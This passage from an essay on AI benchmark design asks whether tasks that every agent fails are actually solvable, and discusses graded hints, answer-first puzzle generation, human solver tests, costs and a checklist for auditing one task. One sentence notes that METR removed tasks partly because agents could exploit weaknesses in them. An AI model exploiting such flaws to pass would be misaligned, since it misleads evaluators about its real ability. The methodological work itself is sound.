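Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also examined transcripts and found that some agents failed at the part of the task that was meant to be hard, while others spent most of their effort on setup. When the records were incomplete, the researchers left the cause of failure undecided. So the label "certified-unsolved candidate" doesn't mean that agents lack the skill the task was written to test.

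### Graded hints

Transcripts show where an agent went wrong, but not what would have helped. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment to find out. Evaluators would write hints in advance, add them to the prompt in fixed stages, and repeat the task at each stage with the same model, harness, budget and verifier.

For a programming task, the stages might be:

1. The original instruction.
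2. The name of the file that contains the problem.
3. A description of the problem.
4. The method for solving it.
5. The complete solution, which the agent only has to enter.

The last stage is a control, because an agent that fails even with the complete solution is probably facing a fault in the harness, the environment or the verifier. If agents pass only at the fourth stage, they can carry out the method but didn't find it themselves. A pass at any stage also proves that the verifier accepts an agent's work under test conditions, which running the reference solution alone doesn't show.

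A jump in the pass rate after a small hint is harder to interpret. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest that the original failure may have come from missing context. Bercovich goes further and calls a task weak if adding one disputed fact makes it easy. That is right when the fact is an arbitrary convention, such as the name of an output field. But a task about diagnosing a fault can consist entirely of finding one fact, such as which setting is wrong, and giving the agent that fact would make almost any such task easy. Evaluators therefore need to check whether a skilled person could have found the fact in the materials provided, because if so, the failure is still evidence about the agent.

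The experiment would be affordable, at about $16,000 for all 78 candidate tasks. The Terminal-Bench trials cost about $4 per agent run, so ten runs at each of five stages would cost about $200 per task. The actual total would probably be higher, since agents use more tokens on hard tasks.

### Generating tasks from their solutions

Evaluators who generate puzzles with a program can guarantee a solution by choosing the answer first. For a sliding-tile puzzle, the program starts with the solved puzzle and makes random legal moves, so reversing those moves solves it. For the restaurant version of 3-SAT, the program picks a food order and then adds only diners whom that order satisfies.

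This method can make the answer easier to guess. A diner can like or dislike three given dishes in eight ways, and any order satisfies seven of them. Across those seven, 12 of the 21 preferences, or 57%, agree with the chosen order. With enough diners, a solver can often recover the order by including each dish that more people like than dislike. An evaluator can avoid this by generating problems without choosing an answer first, running an exact solver on each, and keeping those with a solution, but the solver may take a long time on large problems.

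Starting from the answer can also produce an unsolvable task. Bercovich sees this risk in tasks built on artificial data, where task authors scramble or remove information and ask the agent to recover it, but don't check that what remains is enough. The intended answer passes because the program started from it, but the task may contain nothing that points to that answer.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's software replays recorded games to confirm that a known winning series of actions still wins. It also maps the positions a player can reach and estimates how often random play would complete a level. The developers reject levels that random play completes more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy opening ones. When a game is too large to map completely, the software stops searching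 at a limit, so failing to find a win doesn't prove that none exists.

### People who have solved the task

A solution from someone who worked without help is better evidence that a task can be solved than its author's own solution, because that person started with only the instructions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) used this check in *ARC-AGI-2*, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. They tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final benchmark, and at least two of them solved it. The best models scored 3% in May 2025, and the human results ruled out unsolvable puzzles as the reason.

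The ARC-AGI-3 developers kept the minimum of two solvers and had ten people try each game. This tests whether people find the game easy, which is stricter than testing whether it has a solution. For example, a game that one person in ten can solve has only a 26% chance of passing. When a game fails, its developer looks for levels where many players gave up and watches recordings to see where they got stuck.

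Failure by models or by a small group of people does not prove that a task is unsolvable. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that for 98.8% of the tasks in the original ARC benchmark, at least one of about ten people found the solution. It notes that more people or more attempts would probably have raised this figure.

A human solution also doesn't show that a model can reach the answer through its own interface. People see the ARC-AGI-3 games as coloured images, while models receive the positions through a programming interface. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the standard set-up and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed using other games from the benchmark. The second score shows that the interface gives the model enough information to solve that game. On another game, the model scored 0% with both set-ups, so the human solutions are the only evidence that it can be solved.

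Human tests are hardest to arrange for long tasks. In an update to its time horizons, METR (2026) reports that it has measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expects to take a person eight hours or more, and that the other 26 times are estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that where reliable measurements are missing, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took in a quality check. Of these two, only a completed quality check shows that a person can do the task. METR has good reason to be careful with untested tasks, since in the same update it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or weaknesses that agents could exploit.

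### What the checks cost

The basic controls are cheap. A finished reference solution runs without a model, so Terminal-Bench's maintainers could rerun the solutions for the 53 tasks with only one recorded run for little more than the cost of the computers. This would be the easiest way to strengthen the audit.

Expert work takes much more time. Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took well over forty hours of work by the author and reviewer together, spread over months. One successful attempt at each of the 26 long METR tasks without a measured time would take at least 208 hours in total if the estimates are right, and failed attempts would add to that.

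Tests with members of the public cost less per task, but they only suit tasks that need no training. ARC Prize had 486 people play 414 candidate games for a total of 428 hours, and only 135 of the games made it into the benchmark. It paid each person at least $115 per session, so the fees came to at least $56,000, or about $135 per candidate game.

The resources these checks require are a reason to keep benchmarks small. Bercovich thinks most benchmarks would be better with fewer tasks and more work on each. But fewer tasks make the overall score less precise, so a team that compares similar models may prefer to run the less demanding controls on many tasks and reserve expert review for the tasks that every model fails.

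### Problems that nobody has solved

If every task needs a known solution, a benchmark can't test whether AI can solve problems that people haven't. This is a serious objection now that AI systems have settled several open questions in mathematics. Bercovich's definition allows a convincing argument that a task is solvable in place of a solution, but for most open problems nobody has such an argument.

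One compromise is to use problems that someone has solved but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, which does this with questions from mathematicians' own research. Every problem has a solution, and models can't have read it. But the supply is small. The problems may also be too easy, since at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems in the second round. Thirty referees graded 39 submissions by hand, and each new system requires more grading.

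Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of Erdős problems accepts disproofs as well as proofs, so some questions have to be rewritten as statements that can be proved or disproved. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark replaces the question with three statements, one for each possible answer, and a model can try to prove or disprove each.

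*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark, requires a concrete object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such object exists, nothing the model submits can pass. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) instead uses four AI models to judge proposed solutions to 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. The judges can give credit for partial progress, which makes a failure to solve the whole problem more informative, but there is no official answer to check their verdicts against.

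Some large engineering projects also lack a tested solution. In June, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced challenges that would take a team of experts months, and set no limits on time or computing resources. One is to write a program that draws 3D graphics without a browser or graphics processor. An agent using Claude Fable 5 passed 96.4% of the tests for the older version of the graphics standard and 20.5% for the newer one. These partial scores measure progress even if a complete solution isn't possible.

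The objection is a good reason to include unsolved problems in benchmarks, but it doesn't make a score of zero on them easier to interpret. A correct solution to an open problem is strong evidence of ability, even if nobody knew beforehand that one existed, but a failure isn't evidence of a limit of the model until someone else has solved the problem.

### Checking one all-fail task

An evaluator can apply these checks to a task such as iron-codex in the following order, starting with the cheapest.

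1. **Remove attempts that infrastructure interrupted, and repeat them.** Infrastructure caused fewer than half of the 33 failures on iron-codex, so at least 17 were real. With only 17, the upper bound on the agents' average pass rate would be 16%, compared with 8.7% for 33. For pipeline-tied-weights, no attempts would remain, and the evaluator would have to fix the environment before going further.
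2. **Run the reference solution and an empty submission several times.** The reference solution should always pass and the empty submission should always fail. The reference solution for iron-codex passed in every recorded run. If it had failed, the evaluator would need to repair the task before drawing any conclusion from its score.
3. **Compare the reference solution with the instruction.** A reviewer who knows the field checks that every step follows from information the agent has. If the solution depends on a hidden fact, the evaluator adds the fact to the instruction and tests the agents again.
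4. **Look for exhausted budgets.** If many attempts ended at a token or time limit, the evaluator raises the limit.
5. **Ask someone else to solve the task.** This person sees only what the agent sees. If the verifier rejects their correct solution, the verifier needs repair. If they fail, the result is inconclusive.
6. **Read the failed attempts.** The evaluator notes where each one went wrong and compares this with the difficulty that the author intended.
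7. **Add hints in stages.** This shows how much help the agents need and whether they can pass at all in this harness.

The audit's published evidence on iron-codex covers the interrupted attempts and the reference solution. It supports keeping the task in the benchmark and reporting that the verifier accepts an answer none of the tested agents found. Before anyone cites the task as proof that agents lack a particular skill, a reviewer should read the failed attempts and confirm that they failed at a step that required it.
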